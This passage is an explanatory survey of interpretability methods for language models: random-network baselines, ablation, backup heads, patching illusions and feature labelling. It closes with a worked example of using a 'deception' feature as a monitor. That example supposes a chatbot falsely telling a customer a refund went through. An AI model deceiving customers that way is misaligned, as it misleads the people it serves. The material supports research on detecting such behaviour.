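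The proof covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not. They used the task with two names and Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. With a complex map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage, including before training.

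The map was learned from examples, and its accuracy was low when the researchers tested it on names that were not in its training data. Maps of this kind may therefore be partly memorising names, and a test on new names would catch some of them. In a simpler task with numbers, one of the three proposed algorithms did not match the network in practice, and accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the network's activity seemed to contain the necessary information.

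Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the coordinates but not perform elaborate computations. In the experiments, accuracy with a linear map followed the model's actual ability more closely. But this restriction is good only if networks represent such variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found some in small networks. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that some concepts have non-linear representations.

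*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can mislead by combining causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the researcher's hypothesis. In one example, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The strictest maps, which only rotate the coordinates, failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. Researchers can't solve the problem of false matches just by choosing the simplest possible map, because it may also miss real representations.

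### A significance test against random networks

If methods can find explanations in random networks, one remedy is to require that the trained network do better. Méloux and colleagues, who presented their paper at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, turned this into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and gives the explanation a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure on *B* networks with new random weights and calculates

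*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

The extra 1 on each line counts the trained network. If that network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1).

In the first version of the paper, Méloux and colleagues used 20 networks with random weights to test three claims about what probes can extract from language models. Two of the claims were about BERT, an older language model with 12 layers.

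| What the probe predicted | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | Every layer did better | No layer did significantly better |
| The part of speech of each word | BERT | The probes did better, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, 160 million weights | The probes did far better | The final layers did significantly better |

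The test on reviews had little power to detect a difference between the trained and random networks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer of the trained network has to beat all 20 to be significant at 0.05. If even one random network equals it, the *p*-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so this test does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

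Testing all 12 layers also creates a multiple comparisons problem. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so reaching that threshold requires at least 239 random networks. The significant results for parts of speech therefore can't have survived such a correction. The revised paper uses 100 random networks, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/101, or about 0.0099, still more than twice the corrected threshold.

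Researchers could solve this problem with less computation by using the method that permutation tests apply to clusters in brain scans. They would record the best score from any layer of each random network, then count a layer of the trained network as significant only if its score exceeded nearly all of those. Twenty random networks would be enough, because comparing against the best layer already accounts for the number of layers.

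The geography results also need care, because Méloux and colleagues randomised only the layers and kept the trained vector for each token. The probe's *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it could predict, was about 0.45 before the first layer and fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. (The first version of the paper gave the starting value as 0.12, which contradicts its statement that the value fell to 0.38.) Much of the model's apparent map of the world was thus already in its token vectors.

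The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end the difference was about 25 times the spread among random networks. Like the *z*-scores in the dispute over pain, this ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference. It is large because the random networks all scored similarly.

### Why a random network is not a dead salmon

Correcting for multiple tests removed every result from the dead salmon study because the salmon had no response to the photographs. A random network does respond to its input, so when a probe reads the sentiment of a review from the network's activity, it is using information that the activity does contain.

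A probe can detect sentiment even when a network's word vectors are random. Suppose every word has a random vector of 768 numbers, the size BERT uses, scaled to length 1, and the network represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors. A probe can score a sentence by taking the dot product of this average with the vector for "great" minus the vector for "awful". In a ten-word sentence that includes "great" once, that word contributes about 0.1 to the score. The other nine words contribute random amounts that typically add up to about 0.015, because random vectors of this size are nearly at right angles to each other. The probe can therefore detect "great" easily. It learned that the word is positive from the labels, and the network only had to give different words different vectors.

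Random layers mix these vectors but don't necessarily destroy the information they contain. Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, will almost certainly produce a different pattern of activity for every input if its numbers have unlimited precision.

Correcting for multiple tests does not remove above-chance results from probes of networks with random weights. Suppose such a probe classifies 650 of 1,000 new reviews correctly. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the result is more than nine standard deviations above chance. A Bonferroni correction for a million tests would raise the threshold to only about 5.3 standard deviations.

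Méloux and colleagues also show a simpler case that more closely resembles the salmon. They correlated many summaries of a random BERT's activity with the sentiment of 300 sentences and marked every correlation with *p* < 0.05. They expected a correction for multiple tests to remove these results. The problem with the probes is instead that they are compared with guessing. To claim that training produced the information, a researcher needs a null model that also contains whatever information the input supplies.

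The table compares several possible null models.

| Null model | What remains in it | What a better result from the trained network would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network, without a link between texts and labels | The activity contains information about the labels |
| New noise for every token | The trained layers, without a consistent input | Information about the input affects the result |
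| All weights random | The architecture and the input | Training made the information easier to read |
| Random layers with trained token vectors | What training stored in the vectors | The trained layers added something |

Heap and colleagues' noise control is the closest of these to the dead salmon scan, and explanations of its features scored close to chance, as they should. Sparse autoencoders therefore passed this test in that study, but their scores failed the more demanding comparison with networks that have random weights.

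Even a network that beats all these null models may not use the information. Conversely, a trained network may depend heavily on information that a random network would preserve equally well. For example, BERT might rely on its input vector for "great" to judge reviews, yet a probe of that vector could do no better than a probe of a random network.

### False discovery control for features

Some interpretability claims have the problem that the dead salmon study originally demonstrated, which is that running many statistical tests without correction produces false positives. A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, and a researcher who searches them for features that track sentiment will find some by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method that Barber and Candès introduced in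 *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014).

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the researcher creates it without using the labels, so it can't add any information about them. It should otherwise resemble its original as little as possible, since a classifier can't choose between two near-identical features. The researcher trains a classifier on the features and knockoffs together and calculates, for each feature,

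*W* = size of the feature's weight − size of its knockoff's weight

If a feature adds no information about the labels, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* therefore indicates how many useless features have a *W* of at least *t*. The estimated share of false discoveries is

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*)

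The researcher accepts all features above the lowest *t* that keeps this share within the chosen limit.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 film reviews and the smallest model in Heap and colleagues' study, which has 70 million weights. Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active, with the limit set at 10%. The method accepted 129 of them, with a *t* of 0.158. The limit implies that at most 11 features can have had a *W* of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09 and one more feature would push the ratio just over 0.10.

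The guarantee depends on creating the knockoffs correctly. Enkhbayar modelled the features with bell-shaped distributions, but an autoencoder's features are zero most of the time, so the true error rate may differ from 10%. The paper also calls the other 75% of the features noise or spurious correlations, but the method doesn't support that conclusion, because it may miss a feature that has a weak effect or duplicates another feature. Enkhbayar suggests that features with a strongly negative *W* are misleading, but useless features produce negative values by chance, and the method relies on this.

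Even with perfect knockoffs, a feature that passes has only a statistical association with the label, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. In a random network, a feature that responds to "great" would have a real association with positive reviews, and the method would be right to accept it. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the share of chance findings in a search through thousands of features, but it doesn't distinguish what a network learned from what was already in its input.

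### Several explanations for the same measurements

Méloux and colleagues think the deeper cause of many of these failures is that most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable, meaning that the available measurements allow more than one answer. A researcher may therefore find an explanation that fits perfectly while an incompatible one fits equally well.

Their example is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Suppose a researcher searches for the responsible circuit by setting everything outside each candidate to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The table adds a second kind of test, which forces one part to 1 while the input is 0. The real network then outputs 1.

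| Proposed circuit | Output stays the same without the other parts | Correct prediction when *A* is forced to 1 | Correct prediction when *B* is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| *B* alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| *A* and *B* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits pass the first test. Preferring simple explanations makes things worse, because it rules out the only complete circuit and leaves the other two tied. Forcing each part to 1 settles the question. Adding tests can reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly, but never increase it.

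The diagnosis applies well to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, a successful match is not evidence for one algorithm over another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

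Whether a linear probe can read sentiment from BERT's sixth layer is a question with one answer, which the researcher can measure. The mistake is to treat that answer as evidence that the network computes sentiment. The revised paper makes this distinction in its list of four kinds of failure: errors in estimation, explanations that fit poorly, several explanations that fit equally well, and measurements of something other than what the researcher claims. Its demonstration with a random BERT combines the first and last of these.

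Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on it. When all the features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each input, found 99.9% of the true features.

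A stricter limit on the explanation was enough to recover the features, so the data did contain the necessary information. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, the fourth type found only 43% of them and the other types found between 7% and 9%. The measurements may have been insufficient in that case, or the training may have favoured common features because they improve the reconstruction most.

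Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report every explanation that fits, instead of choosing one. They argue that even if a network implements a single true algorithm, researchers need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. The interventions that would provide this evidence were obvious in the tiny network. Large networks often contain redundant pathways that matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them.

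Comparing the circuit with random networks does not solve this problem. Few random networks would copy their input to their output, so the circuit with *A* alone would outperform almost all of them even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

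## Removing parts of a language model to find what they do

Jonas and Kording's lesion study made a transistor in a microprocessor's adder look as if it were specific to the game Donkey Kong. Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model, or even with a two-part circuit, because an ablation, like a lesion, shows only how the rest of the system behaves without the removed part.

### Two circuits with two parts

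When a behaviour depends on two parts, *A* and *B*, an OR circuit can produce it with either part alone, while an AND circuit needs both.

| Parts still working | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | Works | Works |
| *A* only | Works | Fails |
| *B* only | Works | Fails |
| Neither | Fails | Fails |

A researcher who removes one part at a time from the OR circuit sees no change and may conclude that neither part matters. In the AND circuit, removing either *A* or *B* eliminates the behaviour, so each appears to account for all of it. The separate effects add up to 0% of the behaviour in the OR circuit and 200% in the AND circuit.

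The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, shares out the credit so that it adds up to 100%. The researcher starts with every part removed and restores them one at a time, in every possible order. A part's value is the average improvement when it returns:

value of *A* = average over all orders of (performance just after restoring *A* − performance just before)

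When a researcher restores the two parts one at a time, the whole behaviour returns with the first part in the OR circuit and with the second in the AND circuit. Each part comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both circuits. The researcher therefore can't tell from these values whether *B* is a backup for *A* or a partner that *A* needs. To find out, the researcher has to compare the damage from removing both parts with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Removing both does more damage than that sum in the OR circuit (100% against 0%) and less in the AND circuit (100% against 200%).

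Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical, because *n* parts have 2ⁿ combinations. Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 combinations in groups of 12 neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, but 26 parts have about 67 million combinations, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which parts can be removed, but the networks they test are missing half their parts on average, so the values partly describe a badly damaged model. Testing only pairs is feasible (144 heads have 10,296), but it misses cases where any one of three parts is enough, because removing two of them has no effect.

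### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an OR-like arrangement in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives somebody a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" against "John", which averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

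Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name has appeared twice, and others use this to steer attention away from that name. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. But when they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads supplied the name instead, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. The three original heads would have seemed almost irrelevant if judged by the ablation alone.

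Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the name movers and the backups together. This did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also developed a way to find backups without trying every combination. They remove the known heads first and then calculate, for each other head,

growth = effect of removing the head once the known heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

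This takes two runs per head for each prompt. Ranking the heads by growth identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based only on the intact model scored 0.67. Gong and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 16 other trios of heads, chosen from 5,000 because they were at a similar depth to the name movers and removing them did similar damage. The average score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

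The method works only if the researcher already knows the first set of heads. Some behaviours may also have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for animacy, or being alive, in four models. After removing each circuit, the researchers repeated their search and found almost nothing that could replace it, although the search could have missed a more widely distributed backup.

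### Compensation in later layers

Larger models compensate too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

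For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though spreading damage should make it at least as large. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers of artificial neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a middle layer that contributed 2 points would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6.

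Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages it to develop spare ones. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation in several model families, but the amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the ablation had removed. Researchers therefore can't correct their ablation results by a standard amount.

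Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the later parts are repairing anything. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They varied the signal in these neurons by degrees, from *λ* = 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). For many later parts, the contribution to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

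contribution = *a* + *γ* × *λ*

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is −1.5. In the intact model, the part contributes −1, which opposes the verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes 0.5, which supports the verdict. An ordinary ablation measures only these two points, so the part looks like a backup that switched on, even though it responds to the signal in the same way in both cases.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the part's range. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2's name circuit also fitted. The evidence favours a constant counterweight over a switch, at least for the later parts. The researchers had chosen those parts for their connection to words like "true" and "false". On either account, the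 drop after an ablation can badly understate what a part contributes to the intact model.

### What to put in place of the missing activity

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the part's activity. Setting the activity to zero can disrupt later parts that rely on its usual level, even if that level carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave erratic results, so they used the part's average activity instead. An average preserves whatever all the averaged inputs have in common. If they had averaged over their ordinary sentences, the replacement would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, because every sentence repeated a name. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

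Yavuz showed that the answers can disagree completely. The study gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capitals with two cities to choose from, and selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect.

| Intervention | Fall in the model's preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Use their average from other capital questions | About 0% |
| Use their values from another capital question | About 0% |
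| Set 12 random neurons to zero | About 0% |

The 12 neurons' activity had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. Setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about particular capitals. The neurons had passed the usual checks, since setting random neurons to zero had no effect and the same 12 also mattered on new questions. A chip's clock would pass similar checks because every game needs it, even though it doesn't determine what happens in any of them.

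Silencing part of a brain can also remove a signal that other areas need in order to work, as Otchy and colleagues found in finches. Their birds recovered after a permanent lesion because the brain could adjust. A language model's weights are fixed, so it never adjusts to losing a part. But researchers can replace a part's activity with its value from another input, which keeps the activity at a normal level and changes only the information in it. This is impossible in a finch.

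Replacing a part's values with those from another input can also mislead, because it may insert wrong information as well as remove the right information. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zeros, averages and values from other inputs each change the signal by a different amount, and some push it outside its natural range. When these replacements give different results, the difference may be informative, as it was for Yavuz's neurons.

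### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Even a value from a real input can put the network in an unnatural state if the researcher copies only part of the activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three internal units and outputs whatever number *x* it receives:

first unit = *x*, second unit = 0, third unit = *x*

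output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always zero. The input therefore affects the output only through the third unit.

Suppose a researcher patches along the direction that combines the first two units equally. An input of 1 gives the activity (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the activity along this direction from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run. The patch leaves out the only unit that normally carries the number to the output, but it still works because the difference in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second one.

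They looked for the same effect in GPT-2, using an automated search to find a direction in one layer of neurons that seemed to record the order of the names. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed little to the task. The table gives the fall in the logit difference after each patch. A fall of 100% would leave the model with no preference between the names.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference |
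|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% (a slight rise) |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% |
| One direction in the shared communication channel | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 127.5% |

The direction in the layer lost most of its effect after the component that cannot influence the layer's output was removed, but the direction in the shared channel kept most of its effect. Further experiments supported the view that the direction in the shared channel actually represents name order.

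Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject genuine directions. They applied it to the third unit of the toy network. Part of that unit's direction is also disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

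Their figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. If a researcher rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction then passes the test too. Without rescaling, both directions fail, so the test can't distinguish them in this network.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because patching the direction in the layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts contribute to the answer, so a single part that shifts the logit difference by half is important. Wu and colleagues' more basic objection is to the word "illusion", since the patch reveals a real fact about what the network can do. That is a fair description of the patch, but it doesn't support a claim about how the network normally produces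 its answers.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activity outside its natural range, though this is sometimes harmless. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could recognise the harmful cases. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew exactly which patches relied on those pathways.

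Automated searches for a direction easily found ones that used the planted pathways when those pathways involved neurons visibly outside their normal range. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful patches from these searches got most of their effect from a planted pathway. Measuring the distance between patched and natural activity did not identify the misleading patches, because they were often closer to natural activity than the sound ones. A better test was to limit every later neuron to its normal range and check whether the effect remained. This worked well unless the pathway consisted of an unusual combination of individually normal values.

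In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem is rare in practice. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the directions known to carry the real signal. Researchers should therefore be especially suspicious when a search succeeds after being forced to look in an unlikely place.

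### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes its tests can be just one of many that would pass them. Yavuz gave three models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the first step ("which country?") made the models prefer "France" to "Paris". This kind of switch occurred in 28 of 32 cases, and never when the neurons were chosen at random. But between one and eight of the 12 neurons were enough to cause it, and in 17 of the 28 cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common could do so.

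*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Large networks have so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences in output don't change it.

Researchers often take a difference between circuits as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference with a copying task, in which a model must continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger.

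However, circuits extracted with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. Repeating the extraction under the same conditions also gave a different set of connections. The method seems to find one of many adequate circuits, and small differences in the data affect which one it finds.

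The usual way of checking a circuit can hide this, because researchers often keep every outgoing connection from each part of the circuit, including those the extraction method rejected. Keeping them all raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Makou and colleagues also trained small models that used different parts for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. The negative result for the Pythia models is therefore not just a failure of the tests, although it doesn't rule out specialisation inside individual parts.

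In other cases, different circuits do seem to reflect different computations. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with two names. GPT-2's circuits grouped by the order of the names, and Pythia's by the wording of the prompt. Attention heads received different signals in different groups. A single circuit averaged over all prompts could blend several mechanisms into one that the model never uses.

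The results also depend on the analyst's decisions, as they did when 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that even a coarse claim about which group of layers dominates a circuit changed between defensible analyses 27% of the time among circuits of the same size. The rate was 38% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits were more stable than chance, but not stable enough to rely on one analysis.

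### Statistical tests of circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests. First, the circuit and the whole model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Second, the network's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to the original model's. Third, every connection in the circuit should matter.

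For the third test, they measured how much effect removing an irrelevant connection has. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's connections, measured the change, and repeated this thousands of times. A connection in the circuit failed the test if removing it did not have a clearly larger effect than most of these removals. They used a Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections.

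| Circuit | Matches the whole model | Leaves nothing relevant behind | Has no unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built in by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

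The two GPT-2 circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for names, and about half from the one for years, with little loss. The first two tests are also more lenient than they look, because a circuit passes when the researchers fail to detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

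Another result shows why the damage from removing a circuit is poor evidence by itself. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead.

### Controls for an ablation

The first control is to remove random parts that match the chosen ones in number, type and depth. Without it, a researcher can mistake general fragility for a specific function. On the 6502 chip, removing any one of 44% of the transistors stopped all three games, so a random dozen would include at least one of these transistors 99.9% of the time. Anyone who removed a dozen transistors and saw Donkey Kong fail would have learned almost nothing about those twelve. This control tests whether the chosen parts matter more than other parts of the same trained network, whereas Méloux and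 colleagues' test uses networks with random weights for comparison.

Comparison with random removals can't show whether many behaviours share a part, such as the transistor that handles a carry. To find out, researchers have to measure how removing the part affects other behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports circuits that passed the random-removal control, since removing their most consistent parts hurt accuracy more than removing random parts of the same size. But circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons, so disabling one to stop a behaviour would probably damage others. The behaviours they test must also include some that need the same operation. Otherwise, a general part will still look specific, as the carry transistor did with only three games.

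Removing a part can also make it seem unimportant if a backup takes over. To find such parts, researchers disrupt the whole circuit and restore one part at a time. In an OR circuit, where either *A* or *B* is enough, restoring *A* alone brings back the behaviour, even though removing *A* alone had no effect. Restoring *A* alone does nothing in an AND circuit, which needs both parts. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary for every game could have had such backups.

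Researchers can also hold a suspected backup at its normal activity while they remove the original part, so that the backup can't respond. When Gong and colleagues held the heads they had identified in this way, GPT-2's preference for the correct name fell sharply, which showed that the response of those heads had been sustaining the behaviour.

The most demanding control is to predict what the model will do in cases that played no part in finding the circuit. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 finds the right name by rejecting the repeated one, so repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that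 someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model handles them.

Testing this kind of prediction on the chip would show that the Donkey Kong label is wrong, because untested games that needed the same carry would also fail.

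## Naming what a neuron or feature represents

A misleading name like "the Donkey Kong transistor" can also come from recording a system without removing anything. A researcher finds a neuron or feature that is active on texts about some subject and names it after that subject, which summarizes a tuning curve in one word. When the feature is active on a new text, the researcher concludes that the subject played a part in the network's output, which is reverse inference. The name may be wrong because the feature also responds to other things. Even if the name is right, the network may not use the feature to produce its output.

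### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a feature from its top examples, the few texts in a large collection that activate it most. A researcher or another language model reads these texts and names what they have in common.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that people tend to see concepts they already have, while the network may be using unfamiliar ones. They also complain that interpretability researchers have often treated labels as conclusions rather than hypotheses.

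Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing a wrong label can be. They studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Its top examples among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have had a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

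To see how common this was, the researchers asked annotators whether the sentences in each set of ten shared a pattern. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

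Random directions in BERT's activity looked as meaningful as its neurons. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so those furthest along any direction tend to be similar. Some annotators also found patterns much more easily than others.

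Lists of northern towns show how the first two reasons combine. The ten northernmost towns in Italy are all in a German-speaking area, and the ten northernmost in France are all near the Belgian border. Someone who saw only the Italian list might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking".

A few unusual sentences also appeared on many lists. One question about a rap lyric was among the top ten Quora examples for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the problem remained when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

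Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs changed steadily in the same direction in all four collections, though that is still far more than expected by chance. A label based on one kind of text may therefore be accurate for that kind and wrong elsewhere. Researchers who label features using web pages need to recheck the labels on chat transcripts before using them to explain a chatbot's behaviour.

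### A deception feature and Bayes' rule

Suppose researchers have labelled a feature "deception" and checked it on many kinds of text. The feature fires (its activity exceeds a set level) on 90% of deceptive texts and 10% of other texts. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9, much higher than the 2.3 that Poldrack found for language in Broca's area.

If 1% of texts are deceptive, then 10,000 texts include 100 deceptive ones, and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 990 of the 9,900 others. The probability that a text is deceptive, given that the feature fired, is

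90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. More than nine in ten firings are false alarms, even though the feature detects nearly all the deception. A company could still use it to choose which transcripts to read, since those with a firing are about eight times as likely as the average transcript to be deceptive.

An investigator with a single transcript starts from a different prior. Suppose a chatbot told a customer that a refund had gone through when it had not, and the deception feature fired as it answered. The investigator already knows the statement was false and wants to know whether it was deception or an honest mistake. If half of such false statements are deceptive, the prior probability of deception is 50%, and a Bayes factor of 9 raises that probability to 90%.

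But the false alarm rate of 10% came from texts in general, and the investigator needs the rate for honest mistakes about refunds. That rate could be higher, because the feature may also respond to false statements of any kind, or to customers who complain of fraud. If it fires on 60% of honest mistakes about refunds, the Bayes factor is only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability of deception is 60%.

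The length of the transcript matters too. Suppose the 10% rate applies to each passage, and an honest transcript has 30 passages. If the false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

so finding a firing somewhere in the transcript means almost nothing. The same is true if the investigator looks through thousands of active features for one whose label fits the incident.

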